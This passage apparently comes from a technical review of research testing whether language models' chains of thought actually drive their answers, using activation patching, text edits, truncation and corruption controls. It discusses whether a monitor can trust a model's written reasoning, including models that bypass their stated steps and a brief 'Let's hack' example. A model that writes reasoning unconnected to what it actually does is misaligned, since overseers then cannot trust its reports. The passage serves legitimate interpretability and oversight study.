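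‖*h*‖ (α*ĥ* + √(1 − α²) *û*).

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, *ĥ* is its direction, and *û* is a random direction perpendicular to *ĥ*. The length stays fixed, while α sets how much of the original direction remains, from all of it at α = 1 to none at α = 0.

The experimenters rotated the states in about 65,000 patches that had already produced the right answer, on 100 GSM8K problems in LLaMA 3.1 8B:

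| α | Angle from the original | Patches that still succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 76° | 33.3% |
| 0.00 | 90° | 20.7% |

The steady decline is good evidence that the direction of the state matters. If the patches had worked only by disturbing the model, the angle should have made little difference.

These percentages measure something different from those in Tai's puzzle results, so the apparent contradiction may not be real. Tai tried random vectors on every problem in the sample. Here the experimenters tried them only where the real state had succeeded, so the real states score 100% by construction, and a random vector's successes where the real state failed are not counted. They left out the failures because chance successes among them would inflate the result. Comparing overall success rates requires those cases,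 because real states can also succeed by chance.

The rotation also doesn't show what kind of content matters. A patched model got the right answer 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full working, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a short final answer. Many patches may therefore have worked by making the model reason, not by supplying the solution. A random vector can't separate these explanations because it does neither reliably, but a state from the reasoning for a different problem can, because it may still make the model reason while containing the wrong numbers.

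### States from a different question

Tai tried such states with Qwen and the puzzle prompts. On 30 problems, same-problem states restored 60% of the answers, and states from a different problem restored 43%. A single state reused for every problem restored 55% of 31 answers, compared with 61% for same-problem states and 39% for random vectors. So a state could be useful even if it came from the wrong problem. But the samples are small, and the 22-point lead of same-problem states over random vectors disappeared in the audit of 100 problems.

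In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran both controls on 32 short arithmetic word problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They patched the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, rather than whole hidden states. They took the outputs from a run with a CoT and inserted them into a run without one, at the point where the answer begins.

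They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the CoT run. This divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and can't exceed 0.693.

| Inserted outputs | Mean divergence from the CoT run |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3865 |
| From the same question | 0.2415 |
| From a different question | 0.2594 |
| Random | 0.4018 |

Outputs from a different question reduced the divergence 88% as much as same-question outputs did, while random ones slightly increased it. Most of what the patch transferred was apparently not specific to the question. The question mattered more on a second measure, the right answer's logit minus that of its closest rival. Same-question outputs recovered 17.8% of the gap between the runs with and without a CoT, compared with 9.6% for different-question outputs.

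Dura and colleagues, unlike Tai, did not fix their choices before testing them. For each question, they picked the heads whose patches worked best and then scored those heads on the same question. This inflates the scores for all three kinds of patch, but probably most for the real outputs, because they tried each head with outputs from many tokens and with only one random vector. Their procedure also doesn't require the random vectors to match the real outputs in size. On one problem, the random patch cut the right answer's logit from 20.45 to 12.48, which suggests a severe disturbance.

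A further test shows that noise can easily pick out heads that are important to the model, even though nothing about reasoning goes into choosing them. With a CoT, the model normally solved 21 of the 32 problems. When Dura and colleagues switched off randomly chosen heads, it solved 12. It solved 4 when they switched off heads selected only for their response to random vectors, and none when they switched off the heads they had selected with same-question outputs.

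### States the model would never produce

A vector of the right length can still point in a direction the network hasn't learned to process. Attention scores depend on direction, so an unfamiliar one can make a position attend to the wrong parts of the text. Later layers then use the wrong information, which spreads the error.

A vector of zeros is not neutral either. In Llama3-8B, it gives all available positions the same attention score in the next layer, so the patched position takes in an even mixture of them. Tai attributes the weaker results with zeros in the puzzle cases to the size of the state, but this mixing could also explain them.

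Zhang and Nanda found signs of such a breakdown in the task where a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They corrupted the sentence either by swapping one name for the other or by adding random noise to a name's vector at the input. Certain attention heads normally attend to the correct name and copy it to the end of the sentence. After a swap, these heads showed their usual attention pattern with the names' roles reversed, and patching earlier heads almost restored the normal pattern. After noise, the same patch failed to restore it. They suspect that the noise broke the mechanism they were trying to study, but call the evidence tentative.

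Random vectors are an easy control to beat in an experiment that restores answers, because they may do worse either by lacking the right content or by breaking the model. If they do as well as real states, the particular content of the real states was probably unnecessary. States from another problem are a fairer control because the model produces them, though in a different context. A stricter test uses a source that represents a specific different answer and checks whether the model gives that answer.

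When the patch damages answers, as in the noising that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, unnatural states cause the opposite error. An unnatural state can damage the answer even at a position whose original state the model hardly used, so the answer looks more dependent on that original state than it was.

### When the intervention changes the mechanism

A change can alter the process under study even when the text still looks ordinary. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, based on experiments at Brown University with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used 256 problems, each adding two three-digit numbers, with chains of thought that add the second number one digit at a time. For 111 + 435, the chain is 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

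In the middle step, they changed 511 to 611 and checked what the model wrote next. If it used the changed number, it would write 641 instead of 541. The model followed the change in only 21.1% of the 256 problems. On its own, that result suggests the next step seldom depends on the number before it.

Kang and colleagues then repeated the test with a fixed attention pattern, which sets how much each position draws on each earlier one. They took the patterns from runs on 20 other additions:

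| Attention pattern | Model followed the changed number |
| --- | --- |
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from unaltered runs | 73.3% |
| Fixed, from runs with a changed number | 14.7% |

The last row controls for the source of the attention pattern. It shows that fixing the pattern makes the model follow the change only if the pattern comes from normal runs.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then relies less on the altered number. Their layer-by-layer patching results fit this account. The model mostly followed the change when they introduced it between layers 5 and 19, and mostly kept its original answer when they introduced it earlier or later. An early change leaves time for attention to shift away from the altered number, while a late one probably arrives after the model has used the original number.

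If they are right, interfering with a chain can make the model stop using a step it would otherwise have relied on. Unlike a backup component, which does the same job as the damaged one, this switch changes whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Kang and colleagues also warn of the reverse, where a patch activates a dormant pathway and makes an unimportant state look important.

Subtracting the drop measured in a control doesn't correct for this kind of adjustment, because the measured effect is too small when the model reaches the answer another way.

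The evidence comes mainly from one step in easy sums, and most of the other steps that showed the pattern did so less clearly. The 73.3% figure also describes a model with a fixed attention pattern, which it cannot redirect, so the share of ordinary runs in which the model relies on the number may be different.

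## Interventions that predict the new answer

An experimenter can change a step so that a specific new answer should follow, and count only changes to that answer. For example, Kang and colleagues changed 511 to 611 in a sum and looked for 641 in the next line. This is an alternative to measuring the damage an edit does.

In the earlier example, (23 + 17) × 3, if we change the intermediate result from 40 to 50, a model that uses it should answer 150. A model that was only disrupted by the change might answer 117 or stop halfway, but it would hardly ever answer 150. General disruption therefore adds little to the count of 150 answers, so we have less to subtract using a control. A change to 150 also shows that the model used the number in that step.

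Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran such a test by editing text. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply four-digit numbers one digit at a time. In the working for 8493 × 7, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. It wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered working implies. The most common failures came from steps the model could skip. In the working for 7967 × 1000, a changed carry altered the next digit but not the product, probably because the model copied 7967.

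A result is harder to interpret when the answer doesn't change as predicted than when it does, because the model may have ignored the step, or used it and then made a mistake.

### Lookup chains made of invented words

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched hidden states and predicted the new answers that would result. Their puzzles list facts about invented words, like "The florp of Tazen is Mobit" and "The zindle of Mobit is Karvel", followed by a question that takes two to six lookups to answer. The model writes "Step 1: Mobit", "Step 2: Karvel" and "Answer: Karvel".

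For each step, they prepared a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the florp of Tazen might now be Sulip. The original prompt also says what the zindle of Sulip is, say Denno, so a model that gets to Sulip can carry on to a definite answer. The test has three stages:

1. Run the model on the changed prompt and save the hidden states, at one layer, for the tokens of "Sulip" in its written step.
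2. Run it on the original prompt to the end of "Mobit", with the saved states in place of that word's own states at the same layer.
3. Let the model continue, and count the step as load-bearing if the final answer is Denno.

The load-bearing rate is the share of tested steps that pass. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only puzzles that the model had solved in the required format, which was 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen3-4B they found:

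| Intervention | Answer changed to the predicted one |
| --- | --- |
| Patch the stated step, layer 8 (main result) | 76.9% |
| Patch the stated step, layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the same states into a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |
| Edit the written word | 88.2% |

At most 19% of the step patches changed the answer to something other than the predicted word. A measure of damage would have counted those changes too. The random-position patches also inserted the states for "Sulip", so some of the 11.3% may come from the model using the word despite its unusual position. Subtracting all 11.3% therefore probably removes more than the effect of general disruption.

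In another control, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane inserted states for a word from a different puzzle. The model gave that word as its answer in only 1–15% of cases, depending on the layer, so it did not usually repeat whatever word it received.

However, the saved states may contain more than "Sulip". The model may have worked out Denno before it finished writing the step, and the patch could then copy over the answer itself. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) guard against this in puzzles about counting objects in images by choosing a target that differs from the source run's final answer. In the lookup puzzles, the source run's question could be about a different relation of Sulip, so that its answer would be a different word while the target would still be Denno. Zhang and Lu's patches did not produce the predicted answers.

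### How close the patch comes to the maximum

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% from patching the prompt as the most that a patch could achieve, and say that the stated steps carry about 96% of that effect. Their headline figures don't directly give this number. Dividing 76.9 by 83 gives 0.93, and the slightly better result at layer 4 gives 0.94. If we also subtract the random-position rate from both, the share is

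(76.9 − 11.3) / (83 − 11.3) = 65.6 / 71.7 ≈ 0.91.

A share of 96% would require a maximum of about 80%, so the paper may have used the prompt-patch result for layer 8 alone. By any of these calculations, patching a step changed the answer almost as often as patching the fact behind it. But 83% can't be the true maximum for interventions on a step, because editing the written word changed 88.2% of answers.

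### Why editing the word works more often

For the text edit, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced "Mobit" with "Sulip" in the model's own chain, deleted the text that followed, and let the model continue. Across the same 851 steps, text editing produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. Only text editing produced it for 111 steps, and only patching for 14. The reported percentages imply that both methods worked on about 640 steps and neither on about 86.

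Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the chain of thought overstates how much the answer depends on it. In an ordinary run, a model might get from Tazen to Karvel internally and write "Mobit" only as commentary. Changing that word puts a contradiction in the model's context, and the model may follow the edited text. The edit would then have caused a dependence that was absent from the ordinary run.

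The model needn't notice the tampering for this to happen, and it probably doesn't. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that four reasoning models detected changes only slightly better than chance when warned and no better than chance otherwise. However, their edits inserted, deleted, paraphrased or swapped reasoning, and none changed only a single value.

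The other explanation is that patching misses some real dependence. A text edit changes the word in the input, so every layer processes the new word. A patch at layer 8 leaves "Mobit" in the layers below, where later positions can still attend to it. The invented words also vary in length, up to three tokens, and when the two words differ in length, the patch covers only part of one of them. The model may then receive a mixture of "Sulip" and "Mobit".

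The results fit both explanations. Moving the patch from layer 8 down to layer 4 raised the rate by only 1.4 points, so traces of the old word in the lower layers probably don't explain most of the gap. Mismatched lengths could matter more, and repeating the comparison on words of equal length would show how much. Until then, it is reasonable to treat 76.9% and 88.2% as a range for these puzzles. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds, which is sound only if their explanation is right.

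The gap between the success rates of text editing and patching shrank from 20.2 points on two-step puzzles to 6.6 on six-step puzzles. Patching succeeded 75% to 79% of the time at every length, while text editing fell from about 95% or more to about 86% or less. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take the wide gap on the easiest puzzles as a warning that text editing misleads most where the reasoning looks most fluent, but chain length could also explain it. After an edit to a two-step chain, the model has at most one lookup left to get wrong, so text editing should work nearly every time. If patches fail because they garble a word, they would fail just as often in short chains as in long ones.

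### Layers, chain length and the smaller model

In Qwen3-4B, patches worked in the early and middle layers but had stopped working by layer 20 of 36. In Qwen3-1.7B, they stopped working between layers 12 and 16 of 28, presumably because later positions had already taken in information from the step. Patching in the earliest layers is close to swapping the word itself, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane based their main result on layer 8, although layer 4 gave a higher rate.

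Qwen3-1.7B had a load-bearing rate of 54.8% at its best middle layer and a text-editing rate of 67.6%. Its load-bearing rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's rate hardly changed. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think the fall is a sign that the weaker model's written steps become narration when the task gets hard.

Part of the fall may simply be because the last step is a smaller share of a longer chain. The last step states the answer, so when it is changed, the model only has to copy a word. The 250 puzzles have 1,000 steps, 750 of them before the last, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's 873 text edits on Qwen3-4B must have included last steps. The last step is half of a two-step puzzle but only a sixth of a six-step one. A model that always copied a changed last step, and followed a change to any other step 30% of the time, would score 65% on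 two-step puzzles and 42% on six-step ones, even though it relied on its earlier steps equally in both.

In longer chains, the model also has more lookups to get wrong after the patch. The smaller model's text-editing rate was only 9 to 19 points above its patching rate, so on six-step puzzles even editing the text led to the predicted answer less than half the time. Many of those failures may reflect weak lookup skills. There is also little data on long chains. The margin of error on the 54.8% implies about 340 tests from 120 solved puzzles, or fewer than three steps per puzzle.

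On ordinary benchmarks, the trend with difficulty can reverse, with a corrupted step leading to a wrong answer more often on harder tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step and had Gemma-2-9B continue. The model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu did not predict which answer the corruption would produce, and they acknowledge that in borderline cases the corrupted step may not have caused the error.

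### When a fixed rule gives the answer

Predictions are also possible without invented words if a rule connects the reasoning to the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested twelve models from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. Each model first fills in a structured form and then gives its answer. The experimenters edit the form, place it at the start of the model's reply and let the model write only the answer. The four tasks are:

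- RiceChem: the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked "True".
- AVeriTeC: the model answers yes/no questions about a claim, then decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it.
- TabFact: the model writes a query to check a statement against a table, then gives the result.
- CRUXEval: the model traces a short Python program line by line, then gives its output.

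In one RiceChem example, Qwen3-8B marked seven items "True" and gave a grade of 7. After the experimenters changed one item to "False", the model gave a grade of 6, as the rule requires.

Somov and colleagues score each model on how often its answer matches its own form, how often it matches the edited form, and how often it matches both times. The averages over the twelve models are:

| Task | Matches own form | Matches edited form | Matches both times |
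| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

They emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. They conclude that the forms influence the answers but don't reliably determine them.

Occasional mistakes would also produce a gap like this. Suppose a model always uses its checklist but miscounts one time in five. Its answers would match its own checklist 80% of the time and the edited one 80% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it would match both 64% of the time, leaving a 16-point gap even though it never bypassed the checklist. Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. On RiceChem, the models followed edited checklists almost as often as their own. The drops of about 15 points on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval are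 better evidence that some models ignored the edits.

Predicting the new answer also loses its main advantage on AVeriTeC and TabFact, because each allows only two answers, so any change is a change to the predicted one. A model that guessed at random would give the predicted answer half the time, and the averages of 55% and 48% are close to that. Somov and colleagues report no control edit that would show how often answers change for other reasons.

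CRUXEval has open-ended answers, so its results are easier to interpret. In one example, a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace gives *y* = 4 and the output is 8. If the experimenters change the trace to *y* = 7, a model that relies on it should answer 14. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its own traces 74% of the time and edited ones only 17% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 26% on both. The larger model can probably compute the output without the trace. Answering 8 after the edit would still be correct for the program, so its low score on edited traces is a sign that it doesn't depend on the trace, rather than that it reasons poorly.

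Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the form to an external tool that applied the rule. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases. They mostly attribute the original gap to the difficulty of applying the rule, but for CRUXEval they say the models had been bypassing the trace. Using the tool can't separate these two causes, because the models only have to copy the form correctly and no longer do the calculation or have the opportunity to answer without the form.

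Telling the models to trust the form over everything else had mixed effects. On AVeriTeC, the share of cases in which the answer matched both times rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 31% to 21% for Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed edited forms raised its share on RiceChem from 52% to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised its accuracy from 63% to 92% and left the share almost unchanged, at 29%.

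The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This may be because the experimenters could correct only forms that a model had got wrong, and those probably belonged to harder questions.

### What the artificial tasks leave out

Predicting the new answer requires a task in which each step has one definite consequence. The lookup puzzles make the model more likely to depend on its written text, because it can't answer from memory and is told to write down every step. The 76.9% result shows that Qwen3-4B can rely on its written steps, but it is only weak evidence of how often the model does so when it already knows the answer or can reach it another way.

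Somov and colleagues use more realistic material, including real students' answers, but their method needs datasets that come with correct forms and a rule for scoring them. They also switched off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning, so their results concern short forms, not the long, free-form chains that reasoning models write. In such chains, models repeat themselves, try several approaches and recheck earlier lines, and a changed number may have several sensible consequences. Zhu and colleagues chose artificial tasks because intermediate results are hard to identify even in GSM8K's school maths problems.

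The lines that matter most to a monitor are even less suitable for this kind of intervention. If a model writes "Let's hack" and an experimenter changes it to "Let's solve this properly", no rule determines which specific action should follow.

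## Editing or replacing the written reasoning

For most questions, no rule determines which new answer should follow from a changed step. Experimenters can still cut, damage or replace the text and record whether the answer changes. These tests don't require access to hidden states, but they reintroduce the problem that any interference can disturb a model. In the lookup puzzles, text edits also changed more answers than patches did, so editing the text may overstate how much a model uses its chain of thought in an ordinary run.

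### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests that later work still builds on. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, which wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question.

- Early answering: cut the chain off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
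- Adding mistakes: have a second model write a wrong version of one sentence, delete everything after it, and let the original model finish the chain.
- Paraphrasing: have a language model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, then let the original model finish it.
- Filler: replace the whole chain with a string of "..." tokens.

For early answering and adding mistakes, "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" plots how often the model keeps its original answer against how much of the chain is intact. The area over this curve is zero if the answer never changes. Suppose a chain has four sentences, and the model gives its original answer 40% of the time when it sees none of them, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time as each sentence is added. The area over the curve is then about 0.35.

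| Task | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions, but on fewer than 10% of questions in the three school science sets. On LogiQA it often changed the answer while barely raising accuracy, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model can often answer confidently without its chain.

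### Which test is a control for which

Early answering removes both the words in the chain of thought and the token positions they occupied, where the model could have done some of its computation. Replacing the words with filler keeps the positions. In the model Lanham and colleagues tested, no amount of filler raised accuracy, and long filler lowered it slightly on two tasks. Shortening the chain therefore probably reduced accuracy by removing the words rather than the positions.

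Paraphrasing the chain of thought is a control for adding mistakes to it. In both tests an outside model rewrites part of the chain, but only adding a mistake is meant to change the chain's meaning. Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched accuracy with the original chain, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the effect of the mistakes. The comparison is loose, however, because Lanham and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes by whether the answer changed, but the effect of paraphrasing by accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

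A further control would cut the chain at the same point and let the model finish it without an added mistake. Because the model picks its words partly at random, it may reach a different answer even then. This could be one reason the area is larger for added mistakes than for early answering on all eight tasks.

Removing a chain can also switch a model into a different mode. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Deleting the chain could therefore change many decisions from silence to speech, whatever reasons the chain had given. To separate the effect of switching modes from the effect of losing those reasons, Mendi and Bent compare the full reasoning with both a shortened version and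 neutral filler.

### Early answering in reasoning models

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied early answering to reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, closed the reasoning block and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They recorded the model's answer and the probability of its most likely next token.

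In gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, this probability usually stayed near its starting level and then jumped. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after only 13–23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Later text often contains doubts and rechecks, but cutting it off rarely changes the answer. Scalena and colleagues call it "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

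They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by up to 5 in either direction:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two columns differ in which text was kept as well as in where the numbers were changed. Scalena and colleagues deleted the later text when they changed the earlier numbers, but kept the earlier text when they changed the later ones, so in the second case the model still had an undamaged version of the decisive reasoning. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The later text evidently does affect the answer, so "redundant" describes it better than "epiphenomenal". Damaging the earlier text while leaving the later text in place would show whether the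 later text is enough to preserve the answer.

Scalena and colleagues also left out chains where the model was right without any reasoning, and chains that raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. The results therefore apply to chains that made a difference and don't show how common such chains are. They acknowledge that asking for an answer early has its own effect, because it makes the model commit when it might have kept reasoning.

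They also tried stopping models at the boundary, which a small classifier detected from hidden states. On MATH-500, stopping at the first detection cut reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row cut them by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy.

### When the last line contains the answer

Worked solutions to maths problems usually end with a line like "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this line can determine the result of a corruption test. Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B complete solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted one third of each solution at a time, for example by replacing plus with minus or adding 1 to the numbers. The model's accuracy was 97% with the intact solution, 98% with the first third corrupted, 97% with the middle third corrupted and 21% with the last third corrupted.

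The last third includes the answer line, and adding 1 to the number on that line gives the model a wrong answer to copy. A changed answer after this edit therefore doesn't show that the essential reasoning comes at the end.

Garcia therefore removed the answer line from 300 solutions and left the other steps alone. Corrupting the last third then lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points instead of 76, which Garcia reports as a 19-fold reduction. The ratio is imprecise because only 24 answers changed, 18 for the worse and 6 for the better. An approximate 95% interval for the 4-point drop is 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the true reduction, though large, could be anywhere from about 11-fold to 90-fold.

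In another experiment, Garcia combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

As in Liu's edits to GSM8K solutions, the stated answer mattered far more than the steps. Corrupting the steps lowered the score by only 5 points when the answer line was correct but by 38 when it was wrong, so the model does use the steps to some extent when the answer line contradicts them. A corruption test that always leaves a correct answer line in place would miss most of this effect.

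Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last line of the reasoning, but only 2% of the time when it came before the question. Larger models followed a wrong last line much less often, at 6% for 14 billion parameters and 1% for 32 billion. It made little difference whether the model had written the reasoning itself. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time in its own solutions and 63% in supplied ones.

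The steps can still be useful while a model is writing them. When Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B partway through its own solutions, it gave the right answer 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. The model needs the steps to produce an answer, but once the solution is complete, it can read the answer off the last line.

Garcia recommends three checks for any corruption study:

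1. Ask the question without the chain, and confirm that accuracy is clearly lower.
2. Record where in the chain the answer appears.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the chains end with an answer line, researchers should also repeat the test without it.

The 2023 results need similar caution. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of the chain because their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps. Early answering removes those last steps first, so part of the area over the curve may reflect the loss of the stated answer. Adding mistakes is less vulnerable to this problem because the model writes a new ending.

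### One wrong step on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu also let the model write a new ending after the corrupted step, using only chains that had originally led to a right answer. Gemma-2-9B could ignore the error, correct it openly or reach a wrong answer. It reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Its ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often where its ordinary accuracy was lower.

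However, the type of edit differed too. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators. On the other two sets they changed statements, for example by confidently asserting that a wrong option was right. Changing a number might just be a weak intervention. To separate the two explanations, they tried both types of edit on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the rates of wrong answers:

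| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Changed statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On GSM8K, changed statements did only slightly more damage than changed numbers, so the type of edit doesn't explain the low rate there. Going from the easy task to the hard one raised the rate by 61 points for changed numbers and 12 points for changed statements.

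Jia and Mu fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. Those shares poorly describe the hard arithmetic problems, where the type of edit made a difference of 46 points. The regression gives these problems little weight because only 1,946 of the continuations combined a changed number with a harder task. On two other tasks, one involving logic and one counting, changed numbers did slightly less damage than changed statements, probably because the numbers were irrelevant. An edit seems to matter most when the task is hard for the model and the edit damages something the model needs.

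The clearest evidence for the role of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all use the same format and types of edit. The rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

Some of the wrong answers may have nothing to do with the corrupted step. On a hard question, a model that was right once can easily go wrong when it finishes the chain again. If 15% of continuations on BIG-Bench Hard failed after a harmless edit, for example, the error would account for only about 26 of the 41 points. Jia and Mu have some evidence that the errors mattered, since continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more words from the corrupted step.

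Scoring errors also inflated the rate on BIG-Bench Hard. Two annotators checked 500 continuations. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they put the rate of wrong answers at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, which is the same trend but less steep.

Llama-3.1-8B also showed the trend, with rates of 12%, 63% and 66%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had rates of only 5%, 3% and 17%, although its ordinary accuracy was lower than Gemma's on all three sets. Jia and Mu think reasoning training taught the distilled model to check its work.

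Errors near the beginning of a chain led to a wrong answer most often in these experiments, 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors near the end. Garcia found the opposite on GSM8K because the model received a finished solution whose last part stated the answer. In Jia and Mu's test, the model had not yet written the line stating the answer, and an early error could affect more of the steps that followed.

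### Harmless insertions as a control

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) includes harmless edits in its experiment. It tests nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths, science and logic problems that all of them had solved. The experimenters intervened at five points in each chain, deleted the rest and let the model continue eight times.

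| Kind | Interventions |
| --- | --- |
| Benign | Another model adds a correct step; another model rewords the chain so far |
| Neutral | Random characters in the latest step; a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Adversarial | A wrong step; a false mathematical fact; the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic |

If a model relies on the content of each step, inserting a wrong step should lower its accuracy more than inserting a correct step or an irrelevant paragraph. In most cases it did not. Whichever kind of text the experimenters inserted, the models usually still answered correctly more than half the time on nearly all the problems. This agrees with the low rate on GSM8K in Jia and Mu's study, because problems that even the smallest model can solve are easy for most of the others.

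Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although it was meant to be harmless. It changed much more text than the others, since it reworded the whole chain up to the point of the edit, and it also changed the style. About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt, with phrases like "wait" or "let me check", compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. Early paraphrases also shortened the chains by about 60% in four of the five models in that analysis. In 2023, paraphrasing was a reasonable control for wording because the chains were short and accuracy hardly changed. But a paraphrase may make a reasoning model check its work less, so lower accuracy afterwards is not good evidence that the original wording held hidden information.

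An intervention can also have a large effect on the reasoning without changing the answer. After the Wikipedia paragraph, chains were on average more than three times as long as before. Two models account for much of that increase, but the other seven models' chains still grew by 53% to 167%. Comparing only the answers would have shown almost no effect, although the models needed a lot of extra text to recover.

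Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain, not which one began it. QwQ-32B gave mostly right answers on 97–99% of problems, whether it continued its own chains or those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model did so on only 65–68%, even when it continued chains that QwQ-32B had begun.

### What to put in the chain's place

Replacing the whole chain raises the question of what the new text should keep. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write the reasoning and a second read it, intact or altered, before choosing an answer. One of their eight setups gave these results on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

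| Text given with the question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49.9% |
| The chain's words in random order | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Whole sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| The intact chain | 84.2% |

The intact chain adds 34.3 points. More than half of that gain, 19.7 points, remains when the words are in random order and the text is unreadable as an argument. Restoring word order within sentences adds 13.9 points, and restoring the order of the sentences adds only 0.7.

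Wikipedia passages matched to the chains by topic and approximate length gave almost no gain, so text on the right topic is not enough to help the model. Removing sentences that declared the answer made no detectable difference on MMLU-Pro, although it did in Garcia's experiments. The rest of a chain for a multiple-choice question discusses the options, so it can still point to the right one. When Wang and Wei replaced words from the right option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time, so it was not just matching words in the chain to an option.

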